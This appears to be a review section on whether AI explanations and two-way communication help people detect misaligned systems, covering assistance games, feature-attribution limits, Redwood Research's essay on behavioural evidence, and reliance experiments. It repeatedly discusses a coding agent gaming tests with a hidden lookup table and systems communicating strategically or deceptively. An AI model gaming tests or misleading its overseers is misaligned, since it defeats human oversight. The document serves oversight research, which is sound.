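Mechergui and Sreedharan wrote an algorithm that chooses which facts a robot should ask its user about, and tested it on 25 standard planning problems with part of each goal removed. In 13 of them it needed no questions, because the robot could bring about everything the user expected. In one problem about planetary rovers it asked 29 questions on average out of a possible 55, and in small block-stacking problems it asked about nearly everything. The tests used a simulated user instead of people. This user answered every question correctly, and the robot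 had an exact model of the user's beliefs, which no real system has.

The compiler case has the same structure. Someone who picks the program with the best visible score expects a high score to come from a working compiler. If the agent had asked a question that tested this expectation, it would have warned the user about what it was considering. A system's questions can therefore help people detect misaligned behaviour.

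### Assistance games

A system that treats its goal as settled has no reason to ask about it. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, the modern form of the alignment problem goes back to a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, which presented it as what researchers now call an assistance game. In this game, the person and the robot both score points for how well the outcome satisfies the person's goal, but only the person knows the goal. The robot starts with several candidate goals and treats what the person does as evidence about which is right. What she says can also serve as evidence.

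An invented version of the tea example shows when such a robot would ask. Using the nearest leaves is worth 10 points if the user doesn't care about quality and 0 if she does. Fetching the good leaves takes longer and is worth 7 points either way. Interrupting her with a question subtracts 1 point. The robot estimates a 60% chance that she doesn't care.

| Robot's choice | If she doesn't care | If she wants good leaves | Expected score |
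|---|---|---|---|
| Use the nearest leaves | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Fetch the good leaves | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 9 | 6 | 7.8 |

Asking is the best choice here. But if the robot were 95% sure that she didn't care, using the nearest leaves would score 9.5 and asking only 8.85, so it would use them without asking. That is sensible if the 95% is justified, but if it isn't, the robot makes the wrong tea without asking the question that might have warned her.

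The evidence can also mislead the robot. Mechergui and Sreedharan object that research in this tradition overlooks people's false beliefs about the system. A robot that took the user's plan at face value might wrongly conclude that she cares about ladders. To interpret what she says and does, the robot also has to account for what she thinks it can do.

### What "bidirectional alignment" adds

Assistance games make the system learn about the person. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 400 papers in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* and argue that people have to learn about the system too. Their framework combines "aligning AI to humans", which means building people's values into systems and letting users steer those systems, with "aligning humans to AI". The second phrase means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI, rather than having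 them adopt its goals.

The framework also treats alignment as changing over time. People's values shift, partly because they use AI, so a goal that was right during training may not stay right. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) draws on 172 papers and reaches a similar view, defining value alignment as an ongoing process between people and autonomous agents. On this view, people and AI have to keep communicating during use, as happens with a spreadsheet agent that involves its users as it works.

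These reviews organise the field but do not measure whether two-way communication helps people detect misaligned behaviour. Adapting to a system could make people better or worse at detecting it. A programmer who has learned that agents sometimes game tests knows to look for this, but one who has grown used to an agent's odd shortcuts may no longer notice them.

### People judging a chatbot's account of their values

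In one form of two-way communication, a system states what it thinks a person values and lets the person correct it. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, studied how people react to this. Twenty participants, mostly in their early twenties, chatted with a chatbot about their daily lives over several weeks, sending an average of 159 messages each. The chatbot was instructed to behave like a friend, and its instructions did not mention values. A language model then used the chats to predict how each participant would answer a 57-question survey of values, giving a reason for every answer. The participants had filled in the same survey themselves.

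On the six-point scale, the model matched the participant's answer 30% of the time and came within one point 64% of the time. Random guesses would come within one point a third to half of the time, so the model had learned something, but not much. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. Even so, 13 left the study convinced that AI can understand human values.

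The model's reasons helped some participants find its mistakes. One saw that it had rated wealth as unimportant to him partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, and he called the connection forced. Another had rated his desire for power over people at 2, and rejected the model's 5 as an exaggeration of his curiosity about them. But a third had rated his country's security at 5, and the model gave it a 2 because he never talked about it. That is poor evidence that he didn't care, but after reading the model's reason he began to doubt his own answer.

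Participants sometimes had good reason to change their minds, as when one realised she had misread some of the questions. This makes the results hard to score, because the model's answers could be checked only against what participants said about themselves. Yun and colleagues therefore distinguish perceived alignment from actual alignment. Their study also had no comparison group that saw the model's answers without its reasons, so it cannot show whether the reasons made participants better at catching errors overall.

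### A system that communicates strategically

All of this assumes that the system communicates honestly. A system with a different goal may say whatever advances that goal. Its answers can be plausible and false, like a textbook description attached to the lookup table, and its questions can mislead too. If it asked "Shall I make sure that all the tests pass?", the user would consent without being alerted to the table.

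Users take a further risk when they reveal what they care about, because a system can use that knowledge to persuade them more effectively. Yun and colleagues call the use of apparent understanding to steer people "weaponized empathy". They argue that participants who read the model's reasons could not tell whether those reasons served them or some hidden objective. Their system had no hidden objective, so they are warning of a risk that the study did not test.

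LaCroix replies that he claims only that language is necessary for alignment, and that people who share a language often fail to align their values. This defends his argument but does not help a user talking to a misaligned system. He also notes that agents can cooperate despite a reasonable degree of conflict. An agent that pursues test scores still has reason to ask honest questions about which file format the tests expect. But the conversation becomes unreliable where the agent's goal differs from the user's, and the user most needs to know about those differences.

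Assistance games avoid the problem by assuming that the robot scores points only when the person's goal is met. A reviewer still needs to find out whether training has produced such a system.

A more practical reply comes from economics. LaCroix explains that the usual remedies for hidden knowledge and hidden action rely on an independent party, such as a court, that can verify the facts afterwards. For a coding agent, tests it has never seen can provide this verification. They can check a statement such as "this compiler handles any valid C program" far more easily than "I was not trying to game the tests". If the agent has to state its assumptions and promises in checkable form before it starts, the user can check the finished work against them, whatever goal the agent was pursuing.

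## What an explanation can add in theory

An explanation, like a checkable promise, is useful because it can change what the user accepts. Researchers can use decision theory to express this usefulness as a number and estimate it before they test the explanation on people.

### The value of an explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), Guo, Ustun and Hullman measure an explanation by how much it could improve the decisions of someone who sees it. They describe a decision in four parts. The state is what the person doesn't know, such as whether an output is misaligned. The actions are her options, such as accepting or rejecting the output. The payoff u(a, s) scores action a when the state is s. The signals are everything she sees before choosing, which may include the input, the output and an explanation.

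Guo and colleagues then imagine an ideal reader who knows how often each signal occurs with each state. When she sees a signal v, she works out how probable each state is and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average payoff is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E[u(a, s) | v] ].

Without any signal she has to treat every case alike, and the best she can average is

R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)].

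The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅). Nobody who sees only that signal can average more than R(V), so if the difference is small, the signal can add little.

Suppose that 10% of a system's outputs are misaligned. Accepting a good output scores 1, accepting a misaligned one scores −5, and rejecting any output scores 0. One type of explanation looks suspicious for 60% of the misaligned outputs and 10% of the good ones.

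| What the reader goes by | Good outputs accepted (of 90) | Misaligned outputs accepted (of 10) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she accepts everything | 90 | 10 | (90 − 50)/100 = 0.40 |
| The explanation | 81 | 4 | (81 − 20)/100 = 0.61 |
| Perfect knowledge | 90 | 0 | 90/100 = 0.90 |

No explanation can add more than 0.50 here, and this one adds 0.21. Rejecting the suspicious outputs is the right policy because 40% of them are misaligned and accepting them would lose 1.4 on average.

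If H is the detection rate and F is the false alarm rate, the gain from rejecting whatever looks suspicious is 0.5H − 0.9F. If this is negative, the reader should ignore the explanation, so it is worth nothing to her. This can happen even if the explanation is informative. Suppose it looked suspicious for 30% of misaligned outputs and 20% of good ones. A suspicious output would then be misaligned 14% of the time instead of 10%, but accepting it is still the better choice as long as the probability of misalignment is below one in six (about 17%).

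The value also depends on how common misalignment is. If only 1% of outputs were misaligned, the original explanation would be worthless, because the losses from its false alarms would outweigh the losses it prevented. It would become useful only if the loss from accepting a misaligned output were greater than 16.5. An explanation meant to reveal rare misbehaviour is therefore useful only if its false alarm rate is very low or the stakes are very high. Since people may disagree about the stakes, Guo and colleagues also show how to calculate the value over a range of payoffs.

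### Why an ideal reader needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has the input and the output. They assume that the input and output determine the explanation, so it cannot contain information that she lacks. In symbols, if X is the input, Ŷ the output and Z the explanation,

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ).

Anyone who offers an explanation therefore assumes that real readers don't use all the information they already have, which is usually true. An ideal reader with the compiler's source code would recognise the lookup table in it, but a busy programmer may never open the file.

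The assumption is less safe for explanations based on a model's internals. Two models can produce the same text from the same prompt through different computations. Even an ideal reader who wants to know which model she is dealing with could then learn something from the activations that she couldn't learn from the prompt and the text.

Some real readers have only an imprecise version of the information, and an explanation may make more precise information easier to get. Others have the right beliefs but make poor decisions, and an explanation may help them judge when to trust the system. A reader who doesn't know how explanations relate to good and bad outputs can't benefit in either way. She needs an explanation that states the answer directly, such as the probability that the output is wrong.

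To see whether an explanation could help people, Guo and colleagues first record the decisions A that people make without it. They then calculate R(A, Z) − R(A), which is how much an ideal reader who sees those decisions would gain from also seeing the explanation. In the example above, someone who already rejected exactly the suspicious outputs would average 0.61 unaided and gain nothing from the explanation. Finally, they experimentally compare people's actual payoffs with and without the explanation. A person who had accepted every output, and now acted on a random half of the suspicious-looking explanations, would gain 0.105, half of what was available.

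### Hotel reviews, sentiment and a model trained on toxic comments

Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Highlighting the words that the AI system weighted most raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13). Showing two similar reviews raised it by 8 points. Participants had plenty of room to improve, because their unaided judgements captured only about a fifth of the value available in the reviews.

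Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, with an interval of 3 to 10. Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is deceptive, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps participants reading more carefully or deferring more to the AI. The intervals for random and real highlights overlap, so it is unclear how much the real ones added beyond that.

In the other experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants decided whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. None of the four types of explanation changed accuracy by more than 2 points, and the largest change was a decrease. Some of the explanations contained about half of the value available in the book reviews, but they added almost nothing to what participants had already worked out, since most people can see whether a reviewer liked a book. Guo and colleagues point out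 that a pilot without explanations would have predicted this.

They also applied the method to interpretability used for finding threats. They trained one language model on toxic online comments and another on non-toxic ones. A judge saw a prompt and one model's continuation, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on the toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into many features that researchers can try to describe in words. Three features contained nearly all the available value, but the judge left most of it unused. Accuracy rose by only 2 points with three features and 4 points with five.

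The judge was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for people, so the result is not evidence about human auditors. Guo and colleagues created the fault themselves, so they had labelled examples of both models. A developer looking for an unknown fault has no such examples and cannot estimate how often an explanation would reveal it. The calculation also assumes that the relationship between explanations and faults is stable, but further training may change it.

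### Explanations that let people check the answer

Researchers can calculate the value of an explanation for a given task, but the calculation doesn't show what useful explanations have in common. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the system's answer.

Fok and Weld's test of success is complementary performance, where the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This is stricter than asking whether explanations improve people's accuracy, because people can become more accurate just by deferring to a better system. To beat the system on yes-or-no questions, a person has to overrule more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Fok and Weld therefore list the hotel review experiment as a failure, even though its participants became more accurate.

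Fok and Weld's main example is a system that reports that a maze has a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a long search, but a person can check one by tracing it with a finger. She can therefore accept the answers that come with valid paths and spend her time on the other mazes. A path that runs into a wall, however, doesn't show that no other path exists. If the question were which of three exits was closest, Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would not help, but that the shortest paths to all three would.

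Most explanations in published experiments describe how a system reached its answer instead of helping people check it. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a system wrongly classes a film review as positive and highlights a sentence about the wonderful special effects. The highlight may be faithful, meaning that it shows what the system relied on, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. Fok and Weld conclude that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters less than verifiability. They list 29 results from earlier experiments. Complementary performance, where people and the system together do better than either alone, clearly depended on the explanation in only five, the same five in which they judge that the explanation allowed verification. However, they made those judgements after the results were published.

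As with the maze, an explanation can verify that a system is misbehaving much more easily than it can verify that the system is not. A program that the lookup-table "compiler" fails to compile is quick to check and proves that something is wrong. No comparably short proof exists that a large program contains no hidden table. A system trained towards the wrong goal has no incentive to supply evidence of its own misbehaviour, so a separate tester or monitor has to look for it.

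Fok and Weld admit an exception. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor can see that its reasoning is bad without knowing whether the patient has cancer. They think such cases are rare, because systems often give wrong answers for credible reasons. A system can also be right for a bad reason, and then the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis.

Guo and colleagues object more broadly that an explanation can help without verifying anything, as long as it is correlated with the truth. One example is Jacovi and Goldberg's system, which highlights punctuation when it is wrong. A plain warning that a system is unreliable can also help, by prompting people to rely on their own knowledge. These cases show that verification is not the only way an explanation can help. But it has an advantage for detecting misalignment, because training can remove the correlation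 between an explanation and the truth, whereas a valid path through a maze stays valid whatever the system was trained to do.

Fok and Weld limit their claim to single decisions and say that explanations may be better suited to debugging and audits. Their claim therefore leaves out much of the work of finding a wrong goal. For example, a loan officer can't verify that an applicant will repay, however the system explains its score, but an auditor who learns that the system relies on postcodes may have discovered something important about all of its decisions.

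They also argue that people should rely on an AI whenever it is more likely than they are to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong. This rule would excuse a person who is right 60% of the time for missing every misaligned output from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, because accuracy doesn't reflect how much harm the other 0.001% can do. Using a payoff that includes this harm avoids the problem.

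### What feature scores cannot reveal

An auditor who wants to know whether a system relies on postcodes might use feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that such scores can fail completely at this task. Their theorems cover methods with two properties:

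- Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a set of comparison cases called the baseline.
- Linearity means that if a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Two of the most popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, have both properties.

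The main theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case in question, and that the baseline includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. It also assumes that the model could behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range and follow different straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption.

Suppose an auditor uses only the scores to decide which of two ways a model behaves within the range. Let H be her lowest detection rate over all models that behave in the way she is looking for, and F her highest false alarm rate over all models that behave the other way. By the theorem, H ≤ F, so the scores cannot guarantee her better results than tossing a coin would.

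An invented lender with a single input, income, shows why. The applicant earns €50,000, the baseline is an income of zero, and three possible models give these credit scores:

| Model | Score at €0 | Score at €40,000 | Score at €50,000 | Effect of earning slightly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 50 | The score rises |
| B | 50 | 50 | 50 | None |
| C | 50 | 60 | 50 | The score falls |

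The scores change in straight lines between these points and continue in the same direction above €50,000. By completeness, the attribution for income is 50 − 50 = 0 in all three cases. The applicant can't tell from this attribution whether a pay rise would help her, and an auditor can't conclude from it that the lender ignores income. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any attribution and any pair of behaviours near the case.

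Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the worst-case theorem matters for typical trained models. They trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used attributions to infer which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Some simpler methods did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images.

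The theorems leave several possibilities open. Most methods correctly identify the behaviour of a linear model. The gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as a feature changes, is reliable for sufficiently small changes. An auditor who can run the model can also alter the feature many times and see what happens. If the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, n random queries detect a change of size ε somewhere within a distance δ with probability

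1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raise a false alarm. This can take a lot of computing, about 20,000 queries in their example with ten pixels, and the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The theorems do not apply to explanations in words, chains of thought or methods without the two properties, though none of these gets a guarantee either.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, a lender might train two equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on spending, which rises and falls with income. A faithful ranking would have to differ between the two models, while a stable one would have to be the same for both.

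### Evidence that convinces other people

Even if an auditor finds strong evidence of misalignment, someone else may have to decide whether to withdraw the model. *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, an essay from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade decision-makers to take strong and expensive action. Suppose a tool trained to report what a model knows predicts that a proposed action will have terrible consequences, and that these are not accidental. Redwood Research doubts that decision-makers would act on the warning if nobody could see how the action would cause those consequences, even with an explanation. It expects this even if theory and experiments strongly supported the tool.

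Guo and colleagues' account of the uninformed reader helps to explain this. A company's board may have no idea how often such a tool is right, so a warning from it gives the board little reason to change its plans. The board doesn't need that background to see the problem when a model breaks into another company's system. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, pledged to admit embedded evaluators after disclosing such break-ins. This fits the argument, though it doesn't show that internal evidence would have failed to persuade them.

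Redwood Research still sees many uses for internal evidence:

- It can lead auditors to an input on which the model does something clearly bad, or help people understand why an action is bad. The search must not be too aggressive, since enough searching might make any model look misaligned.
- It can support one interpretation of bad behaviour over another, for example that a model sabotaged research because of a dangerous goal.
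- Researchers can use a detector to test ways of preventing or removing misalignment, especially if the detector is robust.
- Staff who believe the evidence can change their precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act when a detector gives a warning.

The essay also concedes that internal evidence might be enough if it reliably predicted what the model went on to do.

One commenter on *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* expects people to ignore internal findings until a model visibly misbehaves. The commenter thinks investigators will then look for the causes, and tools that predicted the misbehaviour will gain credibility. Another compares this to medicine, where doctors sometimes act on abnormal brain activity in patients without outward symptoms, because doctors have learned from past cases what the pattern means. Redwood Research's author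 agrees that a good track record would help, but doubts that it would help much unless the tools had succeeded many times on models in use.

Other commenters question whether anyone holds the view the author argues against, since most interpretability researchers hope to turn their findings into behavioural evidence anyway. The author answers that people often discuss internal tests with no such step, and reads Dario Amodei's essay on interpretability as an example. One critic finds the conclusion plausible but poorly supported, and suggests studying what persuaded governments to act on tobacco or on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The criticism is fair, because the author relies on a judgement about how people would react and offers no data. The claim is also limited to persuasion, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model is safe should still use all the evidence she has.

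### Predictions for the experiments

If Guo and colleagues are right, explanations should help most when people overlook useful information without them, and very little when people already use it. An experiment testing this needs a comparison group that sees meaningless explanations, such as random highlights, because people may do better with an explanation than without one for reasons unrelated to its content.

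If Fok and Weld are right, people will catch more wrong answers when an explanation lets them check the answer easily. Explanations that only describe the system's reasoning should make people accept right and wrong answers alike. Fok and Weld's argument would be weaker if explanations that don't help people check the answer still helped them catch many more wrong answers, without more false alarms. That result would fit Guo and colleagues' view if the explanations looked different when the system was wrong.

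Based on the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues, auditors who see only SHAP or integrated-gradient scores should do little better than chance at identifying what a model responds to. Auditors who can change the inputs and rerun the model should do better.

Redwood Research's claim is harder to test, because audits normally measure whether auditors find a fault, not whether they convince anyone. A direct test would give decision-makers the same finding with and without a demonstration of bad behaviour, and compare what they do. Audits can still show how often internal tools lead to such a demonstration.

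All of these predictions are less certain when training has rewarded a system for giving convincing explanations, unless people can check the explanations against something the system does not control.

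## Experiments with AI advice that is sometimes wrong

In the largest group of experiments on explanations, people receive AI advice that is sometimes wrong and then judge, for example, whether a car is overpriced or an X-ray shows pneumonia. Some participants also see an explanation of the advice.

Only the cases with wrong advice show whether a reviewer can catch a bad output. Rejecting wrong advice counts as detection, and rejecting correct advice as a false alarm. In several of these experiments the advice is correct 70 to 75% of the time, so overall accuracy can again be misleading.

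Nearly all the AI errors in these experiments are accidental, so people's success in catching them is only weak evidence that they could catch misaligned behaviour. But if explanations don't help people catch even accidental errors, there is little reason to expect explanations to help more with misaligned behaviour.

Some experiments ask for the participant's own answer before showing the advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) explain that without this first answer, researchers cannot tell whether the advice misled someone or she would have made the same mistake alone. With it, they can calculate relative self-reliance:

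RSR = (right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first answers that met wrong advice).

This measures how well people keep a correct answer when the AI's advice is wrong. It leaves out cases in which the person's initial answer was also wrong. Supervisors often know less about a task than the system does, and they need help with those cases.

### What the reviews found

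A review of 106 experiments found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, as Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) report in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, which Fok and Weld call complementary performance. If a system is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, a pair that is right 85% of the time falls short, even though the person gained 25 percentage points. The result does not mean that people do worse with AI advice than without it, and it does not compare advice with and without explanations.

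Another meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite did compare explained predictions with predictions alone. AI assistance improved people's performance, but explanations didn't improve it further. An average effect of zero could still result from a gain when the advice was right and a loss when it was wrong.

Casolin and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own experiment with 274 participants. They compared advice alone with advice accompanied by one of three explanations: the features that mattered most to the system, similar cases, or both. None of the explanations improved reliance on any measure. Participants whose explanations included similar cases relied more on wrong advice, although these explanations seemed to make the system's predictions easier to understand.

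More recent work has not settled the question. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. The interventions, which included explanations, had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who may lack the knowledge to spot a wrong answer whatever information the system gives them.

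Explanations do not always help experts either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's predictions. It was 88.5% when they also saw an explanation, but the difference from seeing predictions alone was not statistically significant.

### Explanations of used-car prices

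The experiment by Mishra and colleagues is one of the most informative recent ones because it reported results separately for right and wrong advice. The 240 participants had bought or evaluated used cars but were not dealers. Each looked at 16 listings from a German website and judged whether each asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had supplied the right answers.

The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. For each listing, the researchers asked the model for one assessment based on the photographs, another based on the technical details and an overall assessment based on both. They chose listings so that the overall advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the separate assessments. Half of each group also got written explanations.

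| What participants saw | Right decisions | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 61.8% | 43.8% | 32.2% |
| Overall advice and separate assessments | 63.1% | 36.3% | 27.9% |
| Overall advice with an explanation | 63.9% | 40.0% | 28.2% |
| All assessments, each with an explanation | 66.9% | 35.4% | 22.6% |

Explanations raised appropriate reliance, here meaning the share of correct decisions, by 2.1 percentage points without the separate assessments and by 3.8 points with them. The overall effect was statistically significant on the researchers' planned one-sided test. The improvement came from participants accepting correct advice more often. They rejected 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a reliable difference. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

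Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups, but would have caught no errors. The higher scores in the lower rows of the table are therefore weak evidence of better supervision. Suppose 250 of 1,000 pieces of advice are wrong. Based on the table, people with the full display would accept 72 more correct pieces than people with the overall advice alone, but also 21 more wrong ones. The display does net harm if accepting wrong advice is more than 3.4 times as bad as rejecting correct advice.

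Showing participants the separate assessments changed their behaviour only when the assessments agreed. Participants then rejected 25.0% of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5% when the assessments were hidden. When the assessments disagreed, participants rejected about 46% of the wrong advice whether or not they could see the disagreement. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, but the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

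Participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not find out whether agreement was a sign of a correct answer. They were also paid a fixed amount, which gave them little reason to put effort into checking. A professional with feedback and something to lose might do better. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to improve error detection because they described how the system had reached its advice without adding evidence about the car. Fok and Weld's verification thesis would predict this.

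### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

The best result for explanations comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers there to find defects in 200 product images. All the workers saw an AI system's score from 0 to 100 for the product's likely quality, and some also saw a heatmap of where it had located a possible defect. Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for the others. The heatmap group also accepted more of the correct predictions and took no longer.

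Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on images with and without lesions, from 79.1% to 83.8%. Senoner and colleagues count both experiments as successes, but heatmaps had opposite effects in the two experiments when the AI was wrong. Radiologists with heatmaps overruled 50.8% of the wrong predictions, and those without overruled 57.7%.

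The table gives d′, the measure of sensitivity to errors, for each experiment. The values are approximate because they come from average rates.

| Experiment | Explanation | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used cars (Mishra and colleagues) | None | 40.0% | 30.1% | 0.27 |
| | Written reasons | 37.7% | 25.4% | 0.35 |
| Factory (Senoner and colleagues) | None | 86.4% | 6.5% | 2.61 |
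| | Heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% | 4.06 |
| Radiologists (Senoner and colleagues) | None | 57.7% | 27.6% | 0.79 |
| | Heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% | 0.94 |

In the factory experiment, explanations made people much better at telling right from wrong advice. In the other two experiments, d′ rose only slightly, and for the used cars the change was not statistically significant in Mishra and colleagues' own test. Participants there became more reluctant to object, which outweighed any gain in sensitivity, so they caught no more errors than before and possibly fewer.

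The factory workers may have done so well because they had a picture of a faultless product beside each image. A worker could compare the spot highlighted by the heatmap in both pictures and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks where the heatmap points still has to judge whether a shadow is a lesion, without a picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make an answer easy to check. But the experiments also differed in the people, the images and the quality of the AI, and nobody varied these one at a time.

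The factory experiment is still a counterexample to the claim that explanations only make people more compliant. The closest equivalent in supervising a coding agent would be an explanation of what a particular line of code should do, so that a programmer could test it. A general account of how the program works would be closer to the used-car explanations.

Other reported successes do not show that people catch more errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the study included only cases in which the advice was right. A participant who accepted all the advice without thinking would therefore have appeared to do well.

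### Good reasons for a wrong diagnosis

Written explanations may carry a particular risk because people like them so much. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, asked 85 doctors and medical students to review chest X-rays with AI advice that was right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

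Across all cases, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. When the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with written explanations alone than with heatmaps, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Yet participants ranked the system with written explanations highest of the four. They also thought the system with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier and were equally accurate. A developer who chose explanations by users' ratings would have picked the type that led to the lowest accuracy when the advice was wrong.

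Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. An explanation can describe real features of an X-ray and still accompany the wrong diagnosis, just as a right diagnosis can come with a description full of mistakes. Kayser and colleagues sorted the cases accordingly:

| | More accurate explanation | Less accurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | Convincing | Confusing |
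| Wrong advice | Misleading | Revealing |

Participants were 10.1 points more likely to accept the wrong diagnosis with a misleading written explanation than with no explanation. When right advice came with good explanations and wrong advice with bad ones, combining text and a heatmap raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation. A poor explanation then served as a warning that the advice might be wrong, like the punctuation marks in Jacovi and Goldberg's example.

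In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues used the same four combinations in a bird identification task with 136 participants. Each person named the species in 12 photographs, saw the AI's answer and explanation, and then answered again. Explanations were either sentences, such as a description of the bird's wings and beak, or pictures of similar birds. An explanation counted as incorrect if it did not fit the species the AI named.

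According to Casolin and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues found that example pictures that conflicted with the AI's answer were particularly deceptive. Participants may have used the quality of the examples to judge roughly whether to trust the AI, instead of checking its answer against them. That shortcut fails whenever a good answer comes with a bad explanation, or the reverse. The AI was also more accurate than many participants, who would have done better by copying it.

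People respond differently to written explanations. In a study that Digital Health Insights reported in 2026, a language model's explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate, but the physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This could help a hospital that sends uncertain cases to a second doctor, though not with errors the first doctor felt sure about.

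### Explanations that exposed a bias

Unlike isolated mistakes, the errors of a misaligned system may form a pattern that people can discover, because the system may repeatedly follow the wrong criterion. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard, 2023) tested a situation much closer to this. Hospital clinicians in 13 American states received predictions from AI models, including some that were systematically biased. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw explanations with the predictions and 231 did not. Each worked through nine written cases of patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

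*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a normal model and its explanations than without AI. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

The explanations did show the bias. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, published by the University of Michigan, where Jabbour worked, describes explanations that highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Bone density doesn't help determine whether someone has pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the highlight had good reason to distrust the prediction.

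This is the most worrying result in the section for anyone who hopes that transparency will expose misalignment. The explanation pointed to the model's fault and its readers were trained clinicians, but their diagnostic accuracy still did not recover. Some may not have known what the highlight meant, and others may have noticed the odd cue but found the diagnosis plausible anyway. The trial measured diagnoses, so it cannot show how many clinicians would have reported the model to its developer. Jabbour concluded that clinicians need explanations they can understand better.

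*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants played a lender who used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. Some explanations revealed that the system penalised borrowers for being women or not being white. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it maximised profit.

The results may have differed partly because discrimination by race or sex in a short explanation is easier to recognise as wrong than a highlighted bone. Another difference is that the biased medical models gave clinicians bad diagnoses, whereas Chan's system served the lender's financial goal in a way participants objected to.

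When their bonuses depended on repayment, Chan's participants still asked for predictions but avoided explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know that a profitable recommendation was unfair. The avoidance faded when explanations were purely financial or the system hid borrowers' demographic details. A supervisor whose pay depends on a system's output may avoid explanations for the same reason, which would limit the value of a right to an explanation.

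### Explanations that persuade

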